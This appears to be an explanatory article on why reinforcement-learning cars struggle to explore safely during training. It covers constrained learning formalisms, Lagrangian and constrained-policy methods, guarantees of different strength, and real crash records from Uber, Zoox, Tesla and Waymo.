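# Why learning to drive safely during training is hard: exploration risks in autonomous vehicles

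## How a car learns by trial and error, and the argument at issue

An autonomous vehicle is a car that can use its own sensors to steer, brake and accelerate without a person at the controls. The rule that turns sensor readings into driving commands is called its *policy*. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Engineers can train the network to imitate recorded human driving. They can also use *reinforcement learning*, in which they let the network drive, score the results, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

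In reinforcement learning, a car learns to drive from the results of its actions. To do this, it has to take some actions whose results nobody can foresee, and on a public road one of those results may be a collision. Researchers call taking such actions *exploration*, and attempting to do so without harm *safe exploration*.

### The learning loop

Lane keeping is a simple example of how the training works. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small two-seat electric car to follow its lane along 250 metres of private road. They started from random weights, so at first the car's steering had no relation to the road ahead.

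At each moment the policy receives a *state*, which here was the image from one forward-facing camera together with the car's speed and steering angle. It returns an *action*, which was a steering position and a target speed. The car then earns a *reward*, a single number. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed, which adds up over time to distance travelled. One attempt is an *episode*. Each episode began with the car in the centre of the lane and ended when the car went faster than 10 km/h or when the safety driver, who sat in the car and watched the system, took control. The driver then put the car back in its lane, which took about ten seconds. Meanwhile the on-board computer adjusted the policy's weights. This *update* took about 25 seconds, and then the next episode could start.

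The update is where the learning happens. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out one of the simplest versions, known as a policy gradient. After an episode, the computer moves the weights in proportion to

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy picks action aₜ in state sₜ, and the ∇ term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the total reward of the episode, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of recent episodes. If an episode beats the baseline, the update raises the probability of every action in it, including the bad ones, and lowers it when the episode falls short. Over many episodes, the actions that helped become more likely.

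Kendall and colleagues used a more elaborate algorithm, in which a second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much future reward an action will bring in a given state. The policy shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. Both algorithms learn from the actions the car has taken and what followed.

### Why the car has to explore

Suppose the car comes to a gentle left-hand bend. The policy turns the wheels by 2 degrees, and the car covers 20 metres before it drifts over the line and the safety driver takes control. If the policy contains no random variation, every later attempt will be identical, and the car will drift over the line at the same spot each time. In the formula above, R will always equal b, so the difference will be zero and the weights won't change. A critic wouldn't help, because it has only received data about 2 degrees in this bend and can't estimate the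 value of 3 degrees.

The car now makes small random changes to its steering angle of 2 degrees. On one attempt the wheels turn by 3 degrees and the car covers 28 metres. On another they turn by 1 degree and it covers 14. These two attempts are enough to show that the policy should turn the wheels further. The short run was as informative as the long one, and nobody could have known to skip it, because nobody knew whether turning more or less than 2 degrees would work better. If a van had been parked beside the line, the short run would have ended in a crash.

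In the real experiment the random change xₜ followed the rule

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

where εₜ is a fresh random number drawn from a bell curve, σ sets the size of the disturbance, and θ sets how strongly the disturbance returns to its average μ. Each value starts from the last one, so the steering wanders instead of jittering. Kendall and colleagues report that they had to tune these numbers with care, because there was a direct trade-off between the usefulness of the noise and the comfort of the safety driver. Strong noise takes the car through a wider range of situations. Weak noise that quickly dies away is easier for a person to anticipate. They applied it only in training, and in tests the car drove on the policy's own output.

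A car steered by random noise alone averaged 7.35 metres between takeovers by the safety driver, compared with 22.7 metres for a car that drove straight ahead at constant speed. Random steering is therefore useful only for what the car learns from it through the training updates. After 35 training episodes, which took 37 minutes, the car needed one takeover on the test run. A version that first compressed the camera image into a short code needed only 11 episodes and 15 minutes of training to drive the full 250 metres without a takeover.

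*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) also describes exploration as indispensable for finding effective driving strategies but inherently unsafe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) makes a stricter claim, that a learner must fail at least a few times if it learns purely from its own trials and its only sign of danger is a signal at the moment of failure. Any method for avoiding every failure must therefore use information from another source, such as a person, a fixed rule, recordings or a model of the road. Much of the disagreement in this field is over which of these sources a car can rely on.

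### Safety during training and safety afterwards

The policy that completed the 250 metres without a takeover looks safe, at least on that road and at that speed. The training that produced it covered 195.5 metres in 11 episodes, so an episode ended about every 18 metres. *Learning-time safety*, the avoidance of harm while the policy is still in training, therefore differs from the safety of the finished policy, and either is possible without the other. For example, a car that stays parked throughout training avoids harm but does not learn to drive.

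Researchers have begun to measure a car's safety during training separately from the performance of the finished policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) includes measures of both. Its "training collision-free rate" is the fraction of training episodes in which the car hit nothing. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments for this problem, describes the goal as a self-driving car that can learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

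Working on either kind of safety requires a way to write it down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show why the obvious way, adding a large penalty for accidents to the reward, works badly when accidents are rare. Suppose an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre scores between −1 and 1, an accident scores −r, and accidents happen with probability p. The penalty then lowers the average reward by only p × r. If one manoeuvre in 100,000 ends in an accident, r has to be well above 100,000 to outweigh the benefit of overtaking briskly. But the variance of the total reward grows with p × r², which is then also far more than 100,000. Almost every batch of training data will contain no accidents, and when one does occur, its penalty will dominate the update.

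Safety researchers therefore often keep a separate account for harm. The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the constraint adds a budget:

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ c(sₜ) ] ≤ κ

E stands for the expected value, the average over many episodes, r for reward and c for cost. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most κ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) uses a cost of 1 for an unsafe state, such as a collision, and 0 for every other state. An unsafe state ends the episode, so the expected total cost is the probability that an episode ends in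 an unsafe state. With κ = 0.001 the policy may crash at most once in a thousand episodes on average, and with κ = 0 it must never crash.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration. The formalism is attractive because no gain in speed or comfort can offset a cost above κ. However, it doesn't solve the problem of rarity, because the expected cost is still an average over events that hardly ever happen, and it still has to be estimated.

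The formula also constrains only the final policy, not the policies the car uses while learning. Turchetta and colleagues point out that several existing methods for CMDPs break the limit repeatedly during training before reaching a policy that nearly meets it. Safety during learning is a stronger requirement, because every policy the car uses in successive episodes, π₁, π₂, … π_N, must stay within the budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) writes the condition in this form. Under this definition, the car may drive poorly in early episodes, but it may not incur excessive cost in any episode.

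### Where a car can gather experience

The data can come from recorded driving, a simulator, or the road itself. Learning from recordings, whether from test fleets or ordinary cars, puts nobody at risk because the learner takes no actions, but a recording of a driver who turned the wheels by 2 degrees contains no direct evidence of what 3 degrees would have done. In a simulator, the car can act freely and crash without hurting anyone, but the simulated road may not closely resemble the real one. On the road, the car's actions have real results, which can include injuries.

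Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data*, describe a similar division of labour. Real-world recordings capture how people naturally drive but are expensive and contain few dangerous events, while simulators can produce rare and risky situations on demand but need careful calibration. They consider unconstrained trial and error unacceptable in deployment, and think reinforcement learning is best used to refine a policy already trained on other data, rather than to teach a car to drive from scratch.

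*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) puts the experience needed for trial-and-error learning at millions of interactions, and links this to the field's heavy reliance on simulation. At ten decisions a second, a million interactions is about 28 hours of continuous driving. The lane-keeping car needed far less, but its task was narrow. Kendall and colleagues also chose their training settings in a simulator first. When another driver wanted to use the road, the researchers stopped the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state, so the car never learned from an encounter with traffic.

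### The argument of Turchetta and colleagues

Turchetta and colleagues, who worked at ETH Zurich and Microsoft Research, open their paper with an example of a task for which existing methods of safe learning are inadequate, which is training a self-driving car. Their argument is only a few sentences long and can be set out as the following premises.

1. **Mistakes during training on the road are very costly.** They can damage property, people and the car itself, so the car has to behave safely while it learns as well as afterwards.
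2. **Much of the training has to happen on a physical car.** Simulations help, but a large part of the work requires something like reinforcement learning on a real vehicle. The paper cites the lane-keeping experiment of Kendall and colleagues at this point.
3. **Existing methods avoid danger only with high probability.** A typical guarantee is a proof that a safety condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number, provided that the stated assumptions are true.
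4. **Existing methods assume smoothness.** They take for granted that a small change in state or action causes only a small change in the outcome. Turchetta and colleagues accept this for certain kinds of drone control. In driving, they argue, a small change in the controls can separate safe passage from collision.

They conclude that learning to drive safely needs another approach and propose an automatic teacher that steps in when the learner gets close to danger.

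Premises 1 and 2 together create the problem. If all the training could happen in a simulator, a crash would do no harm and the exact terms of the guarantees would hardly matter. Premise 2 is also the most likely to become outdated, because it is a claim about engineering practice. In 2019 Ray and colleagues expected more training to move to the real world because human behaviour is so hard to simulate, though they observed that researchers still trained mostly or entirely in simulation.

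Premises 3 and 4 are separate objections to the available remedies. A method could avoid assuming smoothness and still offer only a probabilistic guarantee, or it could offer certainty but only if the world is smooth. Both premises describe methods that researchers still publish. The guarantee that Wendl and colleagues proved in 2026 holds with probability 1 − δ and assumes a known limit on how sharply outcomes can change. Andreas Krause co-authored both that paper and the one from 2020. Whether either feature disqualifies a method for use in traffic is a separate question. The following sections test each premise, beginning with the consequences of training mistakes on the road.

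## What mistakes during training cost on the road

A program that learns a board game by trial and error loses many games, but the losses use only computing time, and each new game starts from the same empty board. Nobody can reset traffic this way after a car makes a mistake. Kendall and colleagues' safety driver could put the car back in its lane after each mistake only because it had not hit anything.

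A mistake on a public road can also injure people who never agreed to take part in the training, and the harm has no fixed limit, unlike the worst possible score in a game. Braking half a second late can dent a bumper or kill a family, depending on who is in front. Turchetta and colleagues' cost signal is the same for both. Engineers could assign higher values to worse crashes, but someone would have to choose those values, and the rare, very large ones would outweigh the rest, as in the penalty example of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

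### Two meanings of "learning on the road"

Training on the road can mean two different activities. In one, the car explores and its policy changes as it drives. In the other, engineers send out a car with a fixed policy that is not yet good enough, record its mistakes, and change the software before the next release.

Most of the known harm comes from testing fixed, immature policies, whereas Turchetta and colleagues were writing about exploration, so the crash records are only indirect evidence for their premise. They do show that an imperfect policy can cause harm in traffic even when a trained person is watching it. An exploring policy would have the same imperfections and would also sometimes take actions without good evidence that they are safe.

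### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car, a modified Volvo, was running the same software release as Uber's other Volvos of that model. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

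The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, followed by its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but the software never correctly identified her.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
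| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Two design decisions explain the sequence. The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time Herzberg's label changed, the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

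The car had time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the collision, it was about 74 metres from the point of impact and moving at 20 metres per second. Stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of 20² / (2 × 74), or about 2.7 m/s², and Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s².

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid the collision only by braking harder than the software's limits allowed. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had ruled out emergency braking that would make a crash less severe without preventing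 it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator was supposed to protect against all of this, but according to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds, and she turned the wheel only 0.02 seconds before the impact.

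The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and not guarding against the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. It had also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its automatic braking would have avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

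The Tempe crash was arguably the result of a badly run test programme, and so may be weak evidence about the dangers of learning itself. A person crossing in the middle of a block is not unusual, and engineers could have staged such a crossing on a closed track. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

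But Uber's earlier record of minor incidents also gave little indication of how serious the next mistake would be. Its cars had driven that 11-mile loop about 50,000 times. In the preceding 18 months, the company logged 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

### The opposite mistake

Uber's engineers suppressed braking because they feared false alarms. Other companies' test cars have since shown that the fear was reasonable.

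Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, tests its software on ordinary cars fitted with extra sensors. In a chronology filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Zoox described two crashes in April 2024, both with a safety driver on board. In Las Vegas, a test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcyclist speeding up to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, the software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the car. The safety drivers could do little because the danger was behind them and a sudden stop is over before a person can cancel it.

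NHTSA opened an investigation that May. Its report, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), attributes four collisions partly to Zoox's software. Three of them caused injuries, and all four involved people the agency classes as vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Zoox took temporary measures the day after each April crash and finished updating its fleet in November 2024. It told NHTSA that neither fault was a defect, because such situations were unlikely and the harm was slight, but it still issued a recall in March 2025. NHTSA's recall notice covers 258 vehicles.

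Hard braking also hurts the people inside. In late August 2026, TechCrunch published an analysis of injury records that employers had filed with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. According to *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, the analysis counted 16 injuries in 2024 and 2025 at the contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and up to eight at Zoox. The typical injuries were sprains, back pain and whiplash, usually caused by a car braking or swerving suddenly without hitting anything. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that a few of the Waymo incidents happened in service depots.

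Some of the injuries were serious. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* mentions a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason. Zoox drivers described cars stopping for debris that wasn't there. Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

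Both companies answered that the numbers are small for the distance driven. Waymo pointed to tens of millions of miles with human operators at the wheel, and Zoox to millions of miles of fleet testing, adding that a car sometimes has to brake hard. Two dozen injuries over such distances is a low rate, though nobody can calculate it exactly because the mileage BGR reports for each company doesn't cover the same two years as the injuries. A collision count would miss nearly all of these injuries, and so would a cost signal that registers only collisions. A learner trained only to avoid crashes might well brake hard at every shadow and injure the person in the driver's seat, yet still look safe by that measure.

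### Crash records with and without a supervisor

Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Tesla must report crashes to the federal regulator, and by January 2026 it had reported 14, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 robotaxi crashes in the latest release of crash reports, which runs to September 2026. Of these, 19 happened with a safety monitor on board, including two that caused injuries, and 24 happened without one.

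Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, calculated that the supervised cars crashed once per 55,000 miles, based on nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once in 500,000 miles, or once in 200,000 with an estimate of unreported crashes included. It is hard to say how bad the robotaxi rate is, because robotaxi companies have to report contacts that most drivers would not mention. Across all 43 reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

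Speeds were higher in Tesla's engineering fleet, which tests its new two-seat Cybercab with human drivers at the wheel. It had four reported crashes in September 2026. The outcome of one, at 53 mph in Philadelphia, is unknown, and two others caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the test driver or somebody else was at fault.

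Waymo, the most mature driverless system, has a very different record. It reports about 171 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. It finds that it had 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82 per cent fewer with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The second figure amounts to 544 fewer injury crashes, which implies that roughly 120 happened when about 660 were expected.

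Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, have reached a similar conclusion from federal data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains how they made the data comparable with reports of crashes by human drivers. They removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the remaining incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

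Not everyone accepts the comparison. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who has written that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. For injury crashes, at least, the gap between Waymo and human drivers is now large.

A crash in January 2026 shows how a mature driving system can limit harm. A Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its software had detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries, CBS News reported.

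A crash record covers only the actions that a particular policy chose and the situations they led to. Exploration means choosing other actions, so Waymo's figures are not evidence that cars can now explore safely. Suppose a finished policy makes ten decisions a second, and an engineer replaces one in 10,000 with an untested variation so that the car can keep learning. At 30 mph, that is one experiment every 17 minutes, or about every 8 miles, which adds up to some 20 million experiments over 171 million miles. If only one in 100,000 of them injured somebody, the experiments would cause about 200 injury crashes, more than the car had in total without them. The real proportion could be much higher or lower, and the 171 million miles can't be used to estimate it, because the car never tried those actions. Each update would also produce a slightly different policy with no crash record of its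 own.

### The case for accepting imperfect cars early

Waymo's figures are relevant to the benefits of reaching a good policy, and they strengthen a moral argument against too much caution. The RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves make that argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* briefly summarizes their work.

1. Human drivers kill a great many people. The figure for the United States in 2015 was about 35,200 deaths on the road.
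2. Cars that drive only a little better than people would prevent some of those deaths as soon as they came into wide use.
3. Holding such cars back until they are nearly perfect does not win those lives back later.
4. Regulators should therefore allow them once they are modestly better than human drivers.

Nobody seriously disputes the first step. The second depends on measuring safety well enough to know that a car is slightly safer, which is much harder than showing that it is far safer.

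Kalra and Groves modelled road deaths under a policy that admits autonomous cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and compared it with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The early policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In their model, it led to fewer deaths in the long run under every combination of conditions they tried, and in the short run under nearly every one.

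Even if all four steps hold, the conclusion doesn't apply to a car in training. Kalra and Groves start their comparison when the car is already 10 per cent better than a human driver. A policy that begins with random weights is far worse than a human driver, and Uber's software in 2018 was also far worse when somebody crossed between junctions.

Supporters of training on public roads can still argue that it would save lives overall by making cars safer sooner. If every car in the country became 10 per cent safer, about 3,500 fewer people would die each year, or nearly ten a day. If exploring on public roads brought that improvement forward by a month, it would save around 300 lives, which would outweigh a handful of deaths in training. This argument is strong if only the total number of deaths matters. The deaths in training are easier to picture than the deaths prevented, but that does not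 refute it.

One objection to road testing is that the people it puts at risk have not consented. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test, and nobody had meaningfully agreed on her behalf. The NTSB found that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests and still had none 20 months after the crash. Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Zoox's strategy was to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". He was talking about a dispute over whether Zoox's robotaxi met federal vehicle standards, but the complaint applies to testing in general.

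Pedestrians have no say in sharing public roads with human drivers either, including teenagers who are still learning.

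## What safety guarantees promise, and why high probability may be too little

Most countries let learner drivers onto public roads under conditions such as having an experienced adult in the passenger seat. Regulators could admit cars in training on similar terms, but they would need to know how large the risk is. Researchers in safe learning try to establish this with proofs. Turchetta and colleagues argue (premise 3) that these proofs establish safety only with high probability, which is too little for driving. Whether they are right depends on what a proof covers, because researchers call methods "safe" under various conditions, some much stricter than others.

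### Four kinds of guarantee

Let π₁, …, π_N be the policies a car uses in successive training episodes. As before, the cost c(sₜ) is 1 in an unsafe state, such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. An episode ends if the car reaches an unsafe state.

The weakest condition is *safety after training*, which limits the expected cost of the finished policy alone:

E[ Σₜ c(sₜ) ] ≤ κ  for π_N

In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) object that many methods are safe only once training has converged, and that the car may have serious accidents before then.

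*A cost limit in every episode* applies the same condition to all the policies:

E[ Σₜ c(sₜ) ] ≤ κ  for each of π₁, … π_N

This still permits collisions, at an average rate of up to κ per episode. A policy can also stay within its budget on average while occasionally taking a very dangerous action (Tomashevskiy, 2026, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*).

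*High-probability safety* concerns the collisions themselves:

P( c(sₜ) = 0 at every step of every episode ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.01, at least 99 per cent of training runs would be free of collisions from beginning to end.

*Safety in every modelled case* has no δ:

c(sₜ) = 0 at every step of every episode, for every f in F

Here F is the set of all behaviors of the car and its surroundings that the model allows. Turchetta and colleagues aim for this condition. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar condition, in which the total cost stays within its budget with probability one.

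Each condition implies the weaker ones if the model is correct and δ is no larger than κ. If the chance of a collision anywhere in training is at most δ, so is the chance in any single episode, which equals that episode's expected cost.

Published theorems often mix these conditions. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in training keeps its expected cost under the limit. Here δ bounds the chance that the car's learned model is wrong, and the cost limit permits some harm even when the model is right. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose subtitle includes "zero constraint violation", also gives a probabilistic guarantee. Its proof divides training into two phases, allows each a failure probability of δ/2, and concludes that every policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

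### One training log, judged four ways

Suppose an engineer trains a car for 10,000 episodes with a limit of κ = 0.001, or one collision per thousand episodes. The car collides 14 times in the first 1,000 episodes, 4 times in the next 4,000 and twice in the last 5,000. The engineer then freezes the policy and tests it for another 10,000 episodes, in which the car collides 3 times.

The car meets the standard of safety after training. Its rate in the test is 0.0003, and even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.0008.

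It fails if the limit applies to every episode. Policies within the limit would have averaged at most one collision in the first 1,000 episodes, and the chance of 14 or more would have been less than one in 100 billion.

High-probability safety is harder to judge. With δ = 0.01, the guarantee allows collisions in one training run in a hundred, and the current run could be that one. The engineer would have to repeat the whole training many times to check whether the guarantee holds. It also doesn't limit how bad a run with collisions can be, so a run with 20 collisions could still be consistent with it.

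If a safety guarantee covers every modelled case, a single collision shows that either the proof contains a mistake or something happened that the model left out.

If the car had collided only once in training, the log would have been consistent with the cost limit in every episode. The verdicts on the other three conditions would not have changed.

### Why constrained learning exceeds the limit on the way

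The most common way to train a policy under a cost limit is a *Lagrangian method*. It turns the limit into a price λ, which the learner pays for each unit of cost. The policy maximises

J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − κ)

where J is the expected reward and J_c the expected cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm also updates the price:

λ ← λ + α (J_c(π) − κ), but never below 0

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, which rises when the cost is above the budget and can fall when the policy is safely below it. The step size α sets how quickly λ changes.

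But the penalty λ rises only after the car has exceeded the limit. Suppose a car can drive cautiously and never crash, or drive briskly and earn 2 extra points per episode but crash in a fifth of them. The limit is κ = 0.01, λ starts at 0, and α is 10. Brisk driving scores higher as long as 0.2 × λ is less than 2, so until λ reaches 10. Each brisk batch raises λ by 10 × (0.2 − 0.01) = 1.9, so the car drives six brisk batches before it switches to the cautious style. If a batch is 100 episodes, that is about 120 crashes.

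The penalty per crash is now 11.4, and each batch without a crash lowers it by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. After 15 cautious batches it is below 10, so brisk driving again scores better than cautious driving, and the car has about 20 more crashes in the next batch. From then on, one batch in 20 is brisk. The average crash rate is 0.2 / 20 = 0.01, exactly the limit, but all the crashes happen in batches where the rate is 20 times the limit.

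Real policies change gradually, so the swings are usually less abrupt. But *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism. The penalty weight is a running sum of past violations, so it responds late and then overshoots. Earlier researchers added terms that respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, but the settings that work for one task often fail on another. Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of the disturbances that the changing policy causes, and report up to 74 per cent fewer violations.

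Their method also starts with a looser limit, equal to the car's current cost, and gradually tightens it to κ, so it permits violations early in training by design. Sootla and colleagues instead start with a very strict budget and relax it, because they found that strict budgets led to smaller bursts of cost. They consider it nearly impossible for a learner without a model of its surroundings to avoid violations completely.

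*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compares a new vehicle control method with two Lagrangian methods. Under both Lagrangian methods, the frequency of unsafe behaviour by the simulated vehicle oscillated in every training scenario. When the penalty weight jumped after a violation, it also magnified the next policy update, which destabilised learning. Each method ran with only one random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how typical these oscillations are.

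*Constrained policy optimisation*, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), has no price to tune. At each update, the algorithm considers only policies close to the current one, predicts their cost, and picks the best of those whose predicted cost is under the limit. Because the step is small, the prediction should be nearly right. The paper includes a bound on how wrong it can be:

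J_c(π_new) ≤ κ + √(2ρ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

ρ is the largest permitted distance between the old and new policies, and γ, a number slightly below 1, sets how much less each later step counts than the one before it. ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. With the typical values γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, and an ε of only 0.001, the last term is 1.4. The probability of a crash can't exceed 1 anyway, so in this case the bound doesn't limit it.

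That is a worst case, and the method usually does far better, but the practical algorithm only approximates the one in the proof. It replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations around the current policy, as *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) explains, and it estimates both from a limited number of episodes. Achiam and colleagues therefore claim that their trained policies approximately satisfy the constraints. That may be good enough for a limit on energy use, but if the limit is one crash in a million trips, an error of one crash in a thousand trips is a thousand times the limit.

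Trained policies can also fall well short of human driving. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, used several constrained methods to train policies on 5,000 recorded traffic scenes from each of two datasets, replayed in a simulator, and then tested them on 1,000 other scenes. A collision or leaving the road carries a 2-point penalty.

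| Average cost per scene | Waymo data | nuPlan data |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded expert driving | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, a common Lagrangian method | 2.03 | 1.57 |

On the Waymo scenes, the costs of the two trained policies had standard deviations three to four times the average, so a minority of scenes probably accounts for most of the harm.

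Hu and colleagues try to get closer to the strictest condition. They define an acceptable policy as one under which the car never enters a dangerous state, and train a second network to predict whether the next few moments of driving will meet that definition. Although the definition allows no violations, training discourages them through another Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that again rises only after the network has detected one.

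### What a small probability adds up to

Suppose that each of 100,000 independent training episodes has a 0.0001 probability of failure, which makes each episode 99.99 per cent safe. The expected number of failures is 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10, and the chance of completing the training without any is about one in 22,000.

If each episode is a mile long, American drivers would have about 0.2 police-reported crashes over the same 100,000 miles, at the earlier rate of one per 500,000 miles, and about 0.001 deaths, at NHTSA's 2024 rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. The car in training would therefore fail 50 times as often as human drivers have a reported crash. To match human drivers, its probability of failure per mile would have to be about 2 in a million if the failures were ordinary crashes, and about 1 in 80 million if they were fatal.

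The calculation changes when δ covers the whole training run, as in the theorem of Wendl and colleagues. A δ of 0.0001 then allows one bad run in 10,000, however many episodes each run contains. But their cost limit applies to each episode separately, so if it is above zero, the permitted cost still adds up over the run. With a limit of κ = 0.0001, the guarantee would allow ten collisions in 100,000 episodes.

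Confirming probabilities this small takes a great deal of driving. If a car fails with probability p on each mile, its chance of covering n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. So after n miles without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

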